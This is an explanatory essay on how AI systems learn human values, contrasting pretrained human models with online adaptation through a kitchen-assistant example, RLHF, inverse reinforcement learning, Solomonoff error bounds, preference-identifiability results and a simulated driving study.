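# Learning human values from human data: building a model of people in advance or adapting online

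## Two ways for a machine to learn what people want

An AI system that serves people needs a model of what they do and what they value. Designers can build this model in advance by fitting it to records of human behaviour and judgement, or they can let the system form it during use, from its interactions with people. Many systems do both. For example, developers train a chat assistant on stored human ratings, and the assistant then also draws on what the user types. How much to rely on each source is both a practical design decision and a disputed question in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want.

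The question took its present form in a short online exchange in 2019. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) had reported that agents which practised only with one another played a cooperative cooking game badly with people, and that practice with even a crude model of human play helped. Rohin Shah, a co-author, wrote a commentary on the possible implications for alignment. A reader replied that a really good strategy might be to learn nothing about humans and simply adapt to whatever player turns up. Shah answered that an agent which updates on the evidence it sees *is* learning about humans. The reader narrowed the proposal to not learning about humans at training time, then asked whether pretraining a human model would be the better solution in general, or only in enough specific cases to matter. Those cases would depend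 on how much human data is available and how easy it is to simulate the problem and extract a reward signal from the environment.

Much of that exchange was spent settling what "learning about humans" means. Several of the terms sound like others with close but different meanings, and much of the apparent disagreement disappears once we distinguish them.

### Five terms and one kitchen

Suppose a family buys a kitchen assistant, a pair of robot arms with a camera and a microphone, which fetches, chops, stirs and cleans while somebody cooks. At every moment the assistant has to choose an action based on the state, which is everything relevant about the situation, such as what is in the pan, where the cook stands and what the cook has just said. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each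 state to a probability distribution over actions. For example, under one policy the assistant might respond to a pot boiling over by turning down the heat with probability 0.95 and lifting the lid with probability 0.05.

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions. In the kitchen, it might award 20 points for serving dinner by seven and subtract 5 for each broken plate. Reinforcement learning finds a high-scoring policy by trial and error. The assistant acts, receives its points, and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned them. It maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

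Nobody can write down the full reward function for a family kitchen, though. A function that only rewards punctuality would miss that a cook finds chopping onions restful and would rather the assistant didn't do it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from behavior. The assistant watches the cook, assumes that the cook's actions score well under some reward function, and works out which function would make those actions sensible. A cook who wipes the board after every ingredient, for example, probably values cleanliness.

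Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses people's judgments instead. The developers show raters pairs of clips of the assistant clearing a table, ask which clip is better, and train a network, the reward model, to predict the answers. They then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to behave in ways the reward model scores highly. Chat assistants were trained the same way, with written answers in place of clips. Lambert describes RLHF as a response to problems that are hard to specify, and points out that the designer builds the reward, whereas in standard reinforcement learning it is a fixed part of the environment that the designer cannot alter. This gives the designer more flexibility but also makes it possible to build a reward that is wrong.

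### Models of behaviour, of goals and of judgements

A human model is a learned or hand-built predictor of what people do, choose or approve of. It is *pretrained* if developers fitted it to human data before the AI system began interacting with the person it serves. An agent that has practised only with copies of itself may have a detailed model of its partner, but this is not a pretrained human model because none of the data came from humans. An engineer's rule of thumb, such as "cooks reach for the nearest knife", is a human model, but it is not pretrained because it was not fitted to data. In language modelling, "pretraining" has a narrower meaning, which is the first long phase of training on text. The two ideas are separate, though a network pretrained on text may well contain a human model.

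Pretrained human models come in three kinds, which differ in what goes in and what comes out.

A model of behaviour takes a state and returns the probability of each action a person might take in it, h(a | s). The simplest way to build one is behaviour cloning, which means recording people at work and using supervised learning to map each recorded situation to the action that followed. Trained on enough hours of cooking, such a model would predict that a cook who has just tasted the soup will reach for the salt, but it would not represent the cook's reasons for doing so. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) call this the black-box approach in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), a study of simulated driving. Their version is a small neural network that predicts the human driver's plan from the two cars' recent movements and the robot car's plan.

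A model of goals stores what people are trying to achieve and predicts their behaviour from it. Swamy and colleagues write the driver's reward as r = θ·φ, where φ is a list of measured features of the situation and θ is a list of weights, one per feature. The features in their study are closeness to the other car, closeness to the lane edges, forward progress, smoothness of control and staying on the road. The program learns θ by inverse reinforcement learning. It then computes the plan that would earn the most reward under those weights and predicts that the driver will follow it. This is a theory-of-mind model because it assumes that people act to achieve goals. It needs only a few weights, and these could carry over to new settings. Weights on speed, saltiness and tidiness, for example, could still apply in a kitchen where the salt is in a different cupboard, whereas a cloned model might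 keep predicting a reach towards the old one. But Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that no value of θ will make the model match real people's behaviour exactly, a problem known as misspecification.

A model of judgements scores an output by how much people would like it. The standard example is the reward model in RLHF. Developers usually relate its scores to human choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a 2-point lead for A gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

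Which kind of model a system needs depends on what it has to decide. To avoid a collision at the stove, the assistant needs to predict where the cook will step, and a table of scores for finished dishes can't help with that. If the assistant is considering something that no cook in the recordings did, such as relabelling the spice jars, a model of behaviour can't help, but a model of goals can at least compute whether the change would serve the cook's apparent goals. A model of judgements can score the relabelled jars directly if they resemble things its raters saw.

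### What counts as adapting online

Online adaptation means changing a system's beliefs, context or weights in response to people while it is in use. In the standard picture, which Murphy (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent holds an internal state, updates it after each new observation, and passes it to a policy that picks the next action. A system can therefore adapt by updating its internal state while the policy stays the same, or by changing the policy itself.

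The tidiest way to adapt online is to update an explicit belief. Suppose the assistant starts out 70 per cent confident that the new cook likes mild food and 30 per cent confident that the cook likes it hot. The cook then adds a second chilli, which lovers of hot food do 60 per cent of the time and lovers of mild food do 10 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.18 for hot and 0.07 for mild. Rescaling the two to sum to one leaves the assistant 72 per cent confident in hot, up from 30. The assistant needs the 60 and 10 per cent figures to make this update, and they describe how people with given tastes behave. This kind of updating therefore relies on a human model even when all the evidence arrives during use. An agent without such a model has to learn what adding a second chilli indicates about a cook's taste while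 it is also learning what this cook likes.

Language models adapt more loosely, through context. The model computes each reply from input that includes the conversation so far, so a user's mention of a sesame allergy can affect every later recipe. The model's weights don't change, and the program keeps no list of hypotheses. The effect ends with the conversation unless the surrounding software saves a note and adds it to the next conversation.

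The most fundamental way for a system to adapt online is to change its weights. The developers, or an automatic process they set up, train the model further on users' ratings, corrections or other records of their behavior. The change persists, and it reaches everyone if all users share one set of weights. Whether the system learned in advance or adapted online therefore depends on which user we consider. If users correct an assistant in March and the developers retrain it on those corrections, it has adapted online to those users, but for someone who buys it in April, the same corrections are part of a pretrained human model.

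Adaptation in this sense requires learning about a person while interacting with them, not just responding to them. A fixed policy can step aside whenever the cook approaches, but it follows the same rules on the hundredth evening as on the first. The everyday use of the word is wider. Carroll and colleagues say that their best agents gained from *adapting* to the human's play, although those agents had finished training before they played with people.

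### Three distinctions that look the same

In reinforcement learning, "online" and "offline" have a different meaning. An offline algorithm must find a policy from a fixed dataset, without collecting more data. An online algorithm keeps acting with its current policy and learns from the results. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recommends the term "offline" because the older terms are misleading. "Off-policy" covers any algorithm that can use data gathered by a policy other than the current one, and such algorithms often go on gathering data as well. Researchers had to split "batch" learning into "pure" and "growing" varieties for the same reason. A recent thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), still includes the same clarification.

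The labels indicate whether the algorithm gathers new experience, regardless of whether a person takes part in it. For example, the kitchen assistant could practise for a million evenings in a simulator with a simulated cook, whose behaviour the developers had cloned from recordings and never updated. This would technically be online reinforcement learning, but the assistant would still depend on a pretrained human model for everything it knew about cooks, and it would not have adapted online to a person.

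The confusion matters most in the training of language models. RLHF commonly counts as an online method because the model writes fresh answers during training and receives scores for them. But the scores come from a reward model, which in the basic recipe developers fit once and then freeze, so scoring fresh answers provides no new information about people. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this point in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* using the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that turning human judgements into a reward model can lose information but not add any. Sampling from the policy being trained doesn't add any either. Training may move the policy a long way towards what the reward model favours, but the system can learn more about people only when a person supplies another judgement, correction or choice.

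The online procedure works better in practice, even though Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the two routes should end at the same policy. They cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which it beat methods that fit the policy directly to the stored preferences. The explanation they find best supported is that, for many tasks, it is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. A fairly simple reward model can then capture the judgements, and training needs to search only the policies that are best by the standards of some simple judge. If so, fresh sampling gets more out of the human data already collected. An assistant that practised clearing tables overnight against a fixed reward model might be much better at it by morning, as the original raters would see it, without having learned anything about the family it works for.

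Another related distinction is between model-free and model-based learning. A model-based agent plans using a predictor of how the world will change, while a model-free agent learns directly which actions work. Since people are part of a robot's world, the predictor may include a model of them, but that model need not be pretrained. Model-free training can also rely on a pretrained human model. Carroll and colleagues placed a cloned human inside the game and trained an agent beside it with a model-free algorithm. The finished agent does not explicitly forecast its partner's behaviour, although its training depended on a pretrained human model throughout. In the driving study, one of the model-based methods alternates between fitting its model of the driver and collecting more interaction with that driver. A robot that worked this way with customers would be model-based and would be adapting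 online. As Swamy and colleagues note, its early encounters would take place while its model was still poor, which could put people off or endanger them.

The last distinction is between predicting what people do and learning what they value. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah described modelling a person as a reward function and a planning module, which takes in that function and the person's surroundings and produces a policy. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour. If the cook oversalts the soup, the cause may lie in the reward function (the cook likes salt) or in the planning (the cook forgot the stock was already salty). There are always other explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. For example, a planner that picks the best action under a reward function R behaves identically in every situation to one that picks the worst action under −R, yet the two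 explanations attribute opposite values to the person. In a post that Shah republished in a series on value learning, Armstrong argued that machine learning cannot work out people's biases and their reward function together without further assumptions, and that a preference for simple explanations cannot replace those assumptions.

A model of behaviour could therefore be perfectly accurate and still not tell us what a person values. *Data for IRL*, an essay on what inverse reinforcement learning would need from its data, lists ordinary ways in which actions depart from values: people follow social norms, give in to temptation, or act on false beliefs. One of its examples is a traveller who takes the long road because they have never heard of the short one. An observer who assumes the traveller knew both will conclude that they like something about the long road. Similarly, the cook might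 walk to the far cupboard for a pan every evening, unaware of the one under the sink. An assistant that only predicts the walk will keep the path clear, whereas one that had the goal right would mention the other pan.

Both approaches have this difficulty. Watching one cook for a year yields more behaviour, but inferring values from it still requires the same kind of added assumption. One advantage of online contact is that the assistant can ask the cook, or mention the pan and see what happens, which it can't do with recordings.

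### Why data, simulation and reward could decide the matter

A model of people can be pretrained only if human data is available, and how good it can be depends on the number of examples and whether they cover the situations the system will meet. A model fitted to one set of situations may fail in another, a problem called distribution shift. Plentiful, relevant recordings favour pretraining. When such data is limited, designers can rely on stronger assumptions about how people act. This was part of the reason for the driving study, since Swamy and colleagues thought it more useful to learn which method suits each amount and source of data than to choose a single best method. In their simulations, a theory-of-mind model whose assumptions were correct needed less data than a black-box model.

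Scarce data can also count against adaptation, because one person supplies evidence slowly. A family that cooks every meal at home gives its assistant about a thousand meals a year, and few of them will bear on any particular question. But people share many values, and *Data for IRL* suggests using what a system has learned from others as the starting point for someone new. An assistant that already knows that hardly anyone wants glass in their food does not need to learn it from this family. The case for adaptation is stronger where people differ from one another or where their preferences change, since old records may no longer reflect what they want.

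Simulability is the extent to which software can reproduce a task, including the people in it, for training. It matters because trial and error takes a great many trials, and trials with real people are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Programmers can simulate a pan and a flame from physics, but a simulated cook requires some kind of human model, so a shared task is only as easy to simulate as the people who share it. In a purely competitive game, an inaccurate human model may do little harm, because an opponent who plays worse than expected only makes winning easier. In a shared task, a partner's unexpected move can hurt both partners' results, as Carroll and colleagues argue. A good simulator could favor either modeling people in advance or adapting online. Designers can put a pretrained human model into it, or fill it with a wide variety of artificial partners and hope the agent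 learns to adjust to a stranger. Without a simulator, the agent has to learn from recordings or on the job.

The remaining condition is whether a reward signal, the observable evidence from which a score is computed, can be measured directly. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. A sensor supplies the whole signal, so the thermostat can keep improving in a new house with no model of its occupants. Computer code can similarly be scored by whether it passes its tests. At the other extreme, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. No instrument can measure that, so a system that needs a score must ask someone or use a model of what people would say. An accurate signal that is easy to obtain favours learning during use, because a system that starts with a mistaken idea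 of people will score worse and can correct itself. Without such a signal, the system cannot correct itself this way and depends on a model of people's judgements that its developers trained earlier.

The dinner example falls between the thermostat and goldfish examples. The assistant can see whether the plates came back empty, but empty plates may mean that the food was good, or that the guests were hungry or polite. An easily read signal can be a poor measure of what people care about, and a system that learns from such a signal every evening will steadily adapt towards the wrong thing.

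The 2019 question was rightly about *combinations* of these conditions, because human data can partly make up for a lack of the other two. Developers can use enough recordings of cooks to train the simulated cook that the simulator lacked, and enough ratings of dinners to train a reward model for a kitchen with no dependable signal. Both substitutes are pretrained human models, and a policy trained against either one can inherit its mistakes.

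## Whether adaptation alone could be enough

The case for doing without human data rests on a theorem about prediction. In the 2019 exchange, the reader who suggested learning nothing about humans in advance gave the reason in a parenthesis: a learner powerful enough to use a simplicity prior makes only a small, finite number of mistakes relative to the best hypothesis it considers. A prior is the set of weights that a learner gives its hypotheses before it sees any evidence. A simplicity prior gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

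- Some computer program could reproduce what a person does, at least well enough to give the right probability for each next action.
- The learner considers every such program and gives each a starting weight above zero, with more for the shorter ones.
- It watches the person, uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the programs that predicted what happened, and predicts with the weighted average of them all.
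- A learner that does this makes a limited number of mistakes, however long the interaction lasts.
- After those mistakes it predicts the person as well as a system that had studied human data for years, so there was no need to study people first.

The errors are provably limited if the assumptions hold. It is still unclear how large the limit is, whether any real system can meet the assumptions, and whether predicting people accurately is enough to serve them well.

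### The limit on mistakes

Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of algorithmic probability, proved the limit in 1978. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, restate it. Let μ be the process that really generates the observations, M the learner's weighted average, and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Then

Σₜ E Σₓ (M(x | past) − μ(x | past))² ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

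The left side sums the squared gap between the learner's probability and the true one over every possible next observation x and every time t. E averages this sum over the histories that μ could produce. The right side is a fixed number, so the gaps have to shrink towards zero.

The reason is easier to see with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which names exactly one next action. Their weights add up to 1, and one of them, with weight w, is true. At each turn the learner predicts the action with the most weight behind it, sees what happens, and strikes out every hypothesis that was wrong. Suppose the learner's own prediction was wrong. The survivors are the hypotheses that backed what actually happened, and they held no more weight than the ones that won the vote, so at most half the weight survives. After m mistakes, at most 2⁻ᵐ of the original weight remains. But the true hypothesis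 is never wrong and still has its w. Therefore w ≤ 2⁻ᵐ, which rearranges to

m ≤ log₂(1/w).

A kitchen assistant that starts with eight equally likely theories about a cook, one of which is true, will make at most three mistakes about them.

If a real cook picks tea or coffee on a whim, every hypothesis of this kind eventually fails and the learner deletes them all. The usual fix is to halve the weight of a wrong hypothesis instead of deleting it. Each mistake by the learner then leaves at most three quarters of the total weight, while the best hypothesis, if it has been wrong k times, still has weight w/2ᵏ. The same reasoning gives m ≤ 2.41 × (k + log₂(1/w)). The learner therefore makes at most a fixed multiple of the best hypothesis's mistakes, plus a constant, but if k grows forever, m can too. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* proves a similar result for Solomonoff's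 method. The method makes finitely many errors if a predictor that knew the true probabilities would, and otherwise it falls behind any rival only by terms of the order of a square root. The reader's qualifier, "relative to the best hypothesis", is therefore essential.

### What pretraining buys

If a person's shortest description is a million bits long and we treat it as deterministic, the simplicity prior gives it a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the limit is a million mistakes. The family that cooks a thousand meals a year might have its assistant make a hundred predictions per meal, or 100,000 a year. The assistant could get every one wrong for ten years without exceeding the limit. A real learner would probably do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Shah objected to the word "small" in the reader's claim, though he did not think the point was central.

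Suppose instead that designers first fit the learner to records of other people, and that this raises the weight of the true description to 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The limit then falls to 20. The records only need to narrow the field to about a million equally plausible people, because 20 halvings reduce a million candidates to about one. The learner still needs the other 999,980 bits, but it gets them from recordings, where a wrong guess about the next action harms nobody.

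Chernov and colleagues proved a general version of this. After the learner has seen a stretch of data x, the limit on its future error depends on K(μ | x), the length of the shortest program for the process *given* x, plus a small term that grows at most like twice the logarithm of x's length. Their example is a sequence that repeats one complicated picture forever. A random colour image of 512 by 512 pixels takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the original limit allows millions of errors, although any sensible method would predict the same picture again after a few repetitions. Once the learner has seen the picture, the new limit drops to a small constant.

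To apply this to people, we can join the old recordings and the new person's behaviour into one long sequence, in which the recordings are the part already seen. The recordings reduce the remaining error only as far as they carry information about this person. Most of what a cook does is common to cooks, and recordings can supply it. But a private habit of salting the pasta water twice appears in nobody else's recordings, so the assistant has to learn it on the job, without help from the recordings. Pretraining can also increase the limit on the error. If the person is unlike anyone in the data, fitting may push the true hypothesis below the weight it started with, which raises the limit, or removes it entirely if the weight falls to zero.

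Nobody can run Solomonoff's learner because, as Chernov and colleagues note, its prior is incomputable. Any real system has to approximate it. Shah made a similar point when he wrote that our AI systems would not be powerful enough to use a simplicity prior. The reader agreed but replied that the prior can be approximated surprisingly well and that many effective learning algorithms aim at similar limits relative to the best hypothesis in their class. That reply is fair as far as the arithmetic goes, since log₂(1/w) applies to any list of hypotheses. But a shorter list, though easier to compute with, may leave out the truth, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states that the Bayesian framework assumes a class containing the correct hypothesis.

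The length of a description also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that this constant can be arbitrarily large. The same cook might take a million bits to describe in one language and twenty in another. Fitting a model to human data amounts to finding a language in which people have short descriptions, and a system that starts without one has to build it while adapting to the cook.

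### From predicting to acting

The mistake limit counts handing the cook the wrong spoon the same as putting sesame in an allergic guest's dinner. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* shows why the severity of an error matters with the example of a cancer test. The patient has a 10 per cent chance of cancer, missing it carries a loss of 1, and a needless treatment or further test carries a loss of 0.01. Acting as if the patient has cancer then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, against 0.1 for doing nothing, so it is the right decision even though cancer is the less likely outcome.

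A learner that knew how bad each mistake would be could be careful in the same way. But how bad a mistake is depends on what people value, which the system is supposed to learn. An assistant with no human data doesn't know that an allergic reaction is worse than a dirty spoon until somebody has one. Limiting the assistant to 20 mistakes offers little protection if any one of them could be fatal.

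The known guarantees also weaken when the learner has to act. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes a general agent that chooses its actions using the same kind of prior. On a pure prediction task, the proven limit on this agent's errors is about 2ᴷ, compared with K for an ordinary predictor. With K = 20, the limit rises from 20 errors to about a million. Each mistake by an ordinary predictor eliminates at least half of the surviving weight, but the proof for the agent guarantees only that each mistake eliminates at least one of up to 2ᴷ programs. The paper describes a "strong feeling (but only weak arguments)" that the true limit is closer to K, and its author could not construct a sequence that did worse. The weak bound may therefore be an artefact of the proof, but the argument for adaptation needs the stronger bound, which is only a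 conjecture for this agent.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a related problem, because it learns the consequences of actions by taking them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices, describes a standard method called Q-learning. The proof that Q-learning converges requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including any that could hurt the people around it.

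A cautious designer might let the assistant only watch and predict until its errors stopped, and then let it act. This would avoid a lot of harm, but the designer couldn't tell from the theorem when the last error would come. Chernov and colleagues note that Solomonoff's method is too general to allow useful guarantees about how good its predictions are at any particular moment. The assistant could predict the cook correctly for a year and then be wrong the first time the pan catches fire.

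### Coordinating with a stranger

Shah's own reply was that the more kinds of partner you have to be robust to, the less you can coordinate with any of them. Suppose you and a partner must each say "heads" or "tails", and you win if you say the same word. You can probably win with a human partner, but Shah wrote that you have no hope with an arbitrary agent.

A better prior over all possible programs doesn't help, because "always say heads" and "always say tails" are about equally simple. If for every possible partner there is an equally likely one with the two words swapped, your chance of matching is exactly one half whatever you say. The game is easier with a human partner because many humans would think of heads first. You need to know this before the game, because you see the other player's choice only after the single round is over.

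Repeated play lets a player learn about its partner and adapt. If the partner has a fixed habit, one or two rounds will reveal it. Coordination is harder if the partner is also adapting, because two players who fail to coordinate and then both switch will fail again. A cook and an assistant who meet in a narrow gap between counter and table have the same problem, and a collision could injure them because one may be carrying boiling water.

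This objection points to a limit on what any adaptive system can do at the start, however clever it is. How much the limit matters in practice depends on how many such moments a task contains and how much harm a failure does. An assistant choosing background music, for example, can make a few bad choices without doing much harm.

### Knowing a person from a kitchen

Shah said that an agent which updates on what it sees is learning about humans. The reader replied with the philosopher Donald Davidson's point, as summarised by Richard Rorty, that someone who believes beavers live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers at all, true or false. They have attached the word to something else. A purely adaptive system could similarly have no beliefs about people.

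The reader worried that a system that only adapts to its surroundings would not need a broad model of people or have to separate humans from the complicated things around them. In the reader's example, it might conclude that wifi and wheels are parts of humans and that humans can travel at over 150 kilometres an hour, so nobody should rely on it to identify what humans value. A model fitted to large datasets of human behaviour, by contrast, has to capture people in a wide variety of contexts, and the designers know where in the system it is and can use it for planning.

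In the kitchen, the assistant could predict what happens that evening very well by treating the cook, the phone timer and the smart speaker as a single source of requests. This does no harm as long as the assistant only predicts. But if it tries to satisfy the requests, it may buy whatever the speaker advertises.

Shah largely accepted the explanation and changed his answer. He thought it likely that AI systems would eventually just interact well with their environment, as the reader had first suggested. But by then he expected them to have a good concept of "human", because he considered humans a natural category that "carves reality at its joints". He expected people to dispute this and did not defend it.

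Simplicity is one reason to model a person separately from the setting. A program that describes a cook once and reuses the description in the garden and the supermarket is shorter than one that starts again in each place. But this saving appears only if the system sees people in several settings. For an assistant that has only seen one cook in one kitchen, "the cook" and "this kitchen when it is busy" are almost the same pattern. Varied experience would separate them, and recordings of many people in many places are the easiest way to supply it.

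Later research on the insides of neural networks gives Shah some support. Researchers have found internal features that respond to people, and even to particular people, in networks trained on images and text without any instruction to learn such concepts. But people made most of that material, and much of it is about them, so the networks had learned from an enormous amount of human data before anyone used them. The findings are therefore good evidence that a network can learn the category "human", but weak evidence that it would do so without such data.

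A system with a usable concept of a human still has to learn what that human wants. Even if it can tell the cook from the speaker perfectly, it has to work out which of the cook's actions reflect what the cook wants and which are mistakes.

### Goals and errors of reasoning

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows a person's complete policy, π, and so can predict their behaviour perfectly. The observer still has to split π into a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all of the person's biases. A pair fits if p(R) = π. Every reward function fits with at least one planner, the one that ignores its input and returns π. The behaviour therefore does not rule out any reward function.

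The paper's main result is that a preference for simple explanations does not eliminate this ambiguity. For example, a cook might pour a third glass of wine most evenings and regret it most mornings. We would say that the cook enjoys wine, wants to feel well, and gives in to temptation. But the same behavior fits a cook who wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, or a perfectly rational cook who wants, at each moment, exactly what they do. In the last case, R is 1 for the observed action and 0 for every other, and p picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

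These odd accounts are very short. Every pair that fits can be run to produce π, so no pair can be much shorter than π itself, and the odd ones add only a line or two of code to it. The account we would give is longer because it needs information that is not in π. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, change how much people will pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a faithful account of the shopper has to specify by how much. It also has to specify what counts as irrational, which people judge differently across cultures and sometimes from one day to the next.

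The claim that every reasonable account is longer is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. The result about opposites is firmer. Reversing both the planner and the reward function, as in the earlier example of R and −R, gives a pair that fits equally well and is about as long as the original in any reasonable programming language. An observer who relies on simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's values from their exact reverse.

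The problem affects both pretraining and adaptation, but it especially weakens the argument from finite mistakes. Because all of these accounts predict the same actions, a learner could have made its last mistake and still have no idea what the person wants.

Asking the person what they want helps less than one might hope, because an answer is also behaviour, and to learn from it the assistant has to assume that what people say they want is related to what they do want. This assumption is usually sensible, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

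*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows that the model that best predicts behaviour can learn almost nothing about the values behind it. The researchers simulated people moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven of the squares. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and half of them also acted with some randomness. A neural network learned the planner and the rewards together from 8,000 demonstrations. With no further assumptions, it predicted actions in rearranged grids better than any other method tested, for every type of person, with an accuracy between 62 and 73 per cent. Yet an agent that pursued the rewards the network had inferred earned on average only 2.6 per cent of what was available.

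### Assumptions that restore an answer

People regularly infer what others want and when they are making mistakes, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them will be enough for data to settle the rest. On AXRP, Shah compared the difficulty to the problem of induction. No amount of evidence rules out an invisible evil god who will turn off the sun tomorrow, and we get by because we dismiss such hypotheses as unreasonable. He thinks some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. The practical question is which assumptions are sufficient and whether they are true of people.

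Shah and colleagues tried two further assumptions, in addition to assuming that each person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The first was that people are close to rational. They trained the network's planner to imitate perfect planning and then let it change to fit the demonstrations, which raised the average reward from 2.6 to 86 per cent of the maximum. The second was that the observer already knows what people want in some tasks and can learn their biases from those tasks. With known rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, the average was about 90 per cent. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that one might get known rewards from real people by paying them in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who weighs chances consistently, whereas twice as much money isn't necessarily worth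 twice as much to someone.

The Boltzmann model is a more precise form of near-rationality, in which people choose better options with higher probability according to a fixed formula. Under the test in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), such a model is strong enough if an infinite, exhaustive set of choices contains enough information to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. The Boltzmann model can pass this test. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), if people compare whole sequences of events in this way and can see everything that matters, their choices fix the total score of every sequence up to a constant. This determines the best policy, even though the rewards of individual steps may remain ambiguous.

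Watching people act, as opposed to asking them to compare, leaves more open even if we assume that they plan well. Rawat and Rust start from the standard formula

log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′),

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value to the person of taking action a in state s, measured in units of the noise in their choices. Behaviour reveals only differences between these values. The reward function log π(a | s), which rewards people for doing whatever they usually do, fits the observed behaviour perfectly, and so do infinitely many others. Some of these pay the cook for getting the salt, and others pay the cook for walking towards the left-hand cupboard, where the salt happens to be. Nobody could tell them apart until the salt moved. A model of goals therefore carries over to new settings only if the observer has picked the right goals from this family.

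Economists have several ways to narrow the family down. One is to assume that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct, that their discount rate is known, and that every state has an "anchor" action, such as doing nothing, whose reward is known. Together, these assumptions determine all the other rewards. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor still fits past behavior perfectly but may mispredict what happens after a change. Another way is to watch the same person in two environments that work in sufficiently different ways, which determines the rewards up to a constant. This result assumes that the planner is known, so it is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's finding that no number of environments is enough when the observer doesn't know the planner.

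If the planner is known, it doesn't have to be rational. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) works out how much about the reward remains ambiguous for people who overvalue the near future, which depends on the assumed model of behaviour. A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent near a dangerous hole moves away from it whichever of two rewards it prefers, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the preference. An over-optimistic agent risks the hole to reach the reward it prefers. An observer who knows about the optimism therefore learns more from this agent, but one who is wrong about it will draw the wrong conclusion.

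All of these replies assume something about people: that they plan fairly well, that their choices follow a certain formula, or that a particular action is worth nothing to them. A system that uses any such assumption to adapt has a model of people before it meets anyone. That model may be a single equation that an engineer wrote down without looking at any data, so a system could in principle adapt without *pretraining*. Its success would then depend on how closely real people follow the equation.

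## How much human data is needed, and of what kind

The more designers can safely assume about people, the less human data a system needs. To measure how much data an assumption saves, or how much harm it does when it is wrong, researchers need to know the truth about the people they are modelling, which nobody knows for real people. Swamy and colleagues therefore ran their driving study on simulated drivers whose rules they had written. They could give one learner exactly the right assumptions and another almost none, then change the driver so that the assumptions became wrong.

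### Merging in front of another driver

The robot car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, so it has to move left. The simulated driver is behind it, in the middle or left lane. The robot car can let the driver pass and pull in behind, which is slow, or it can pull in ahead and rely on the driver to make room, which earns more reward. To choose well, it has to predict how the driver will respond to its movements.

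The researchers picked this task because the robot car could do well in an earlier version without accurately predicting what the driver would do. In that version, the robot car came up behind a driver and tried to get them to change lanes. Most wrong predictions also had the driver moving out of the way.

They compared five methods:

| Method | What it learns | Source of its data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
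| Theory of mind | How much the driver cares about each feature of the situation | Recordings of the driver near a car at constant speed | Merged in front, with the least data |
| Black box, off-policy | A neural network that predicts the driver's plan | The same kind of recordings | Let the driver pass, and did not improve |
| Black box, on-policy | The same kind of network | Repeated rounds of driving with the current model | Let the driver pass, and did not improve |
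| Black box, idealised exploration | The same kind of network | On-policy rounds, plus drives by a robot car that already knew the best policy | Reached the theory-of-mind level with about ten times the data |
| Model-free | A policy for the robot car, with no model of the driver | Trial and error | Did much worse, with several orders of magnitude more data |

The theory-of-mind model had an advantage because it used the same features and planning method as the simulated driver, including the unrealistic assumption that the driver can see the robot car's plan.

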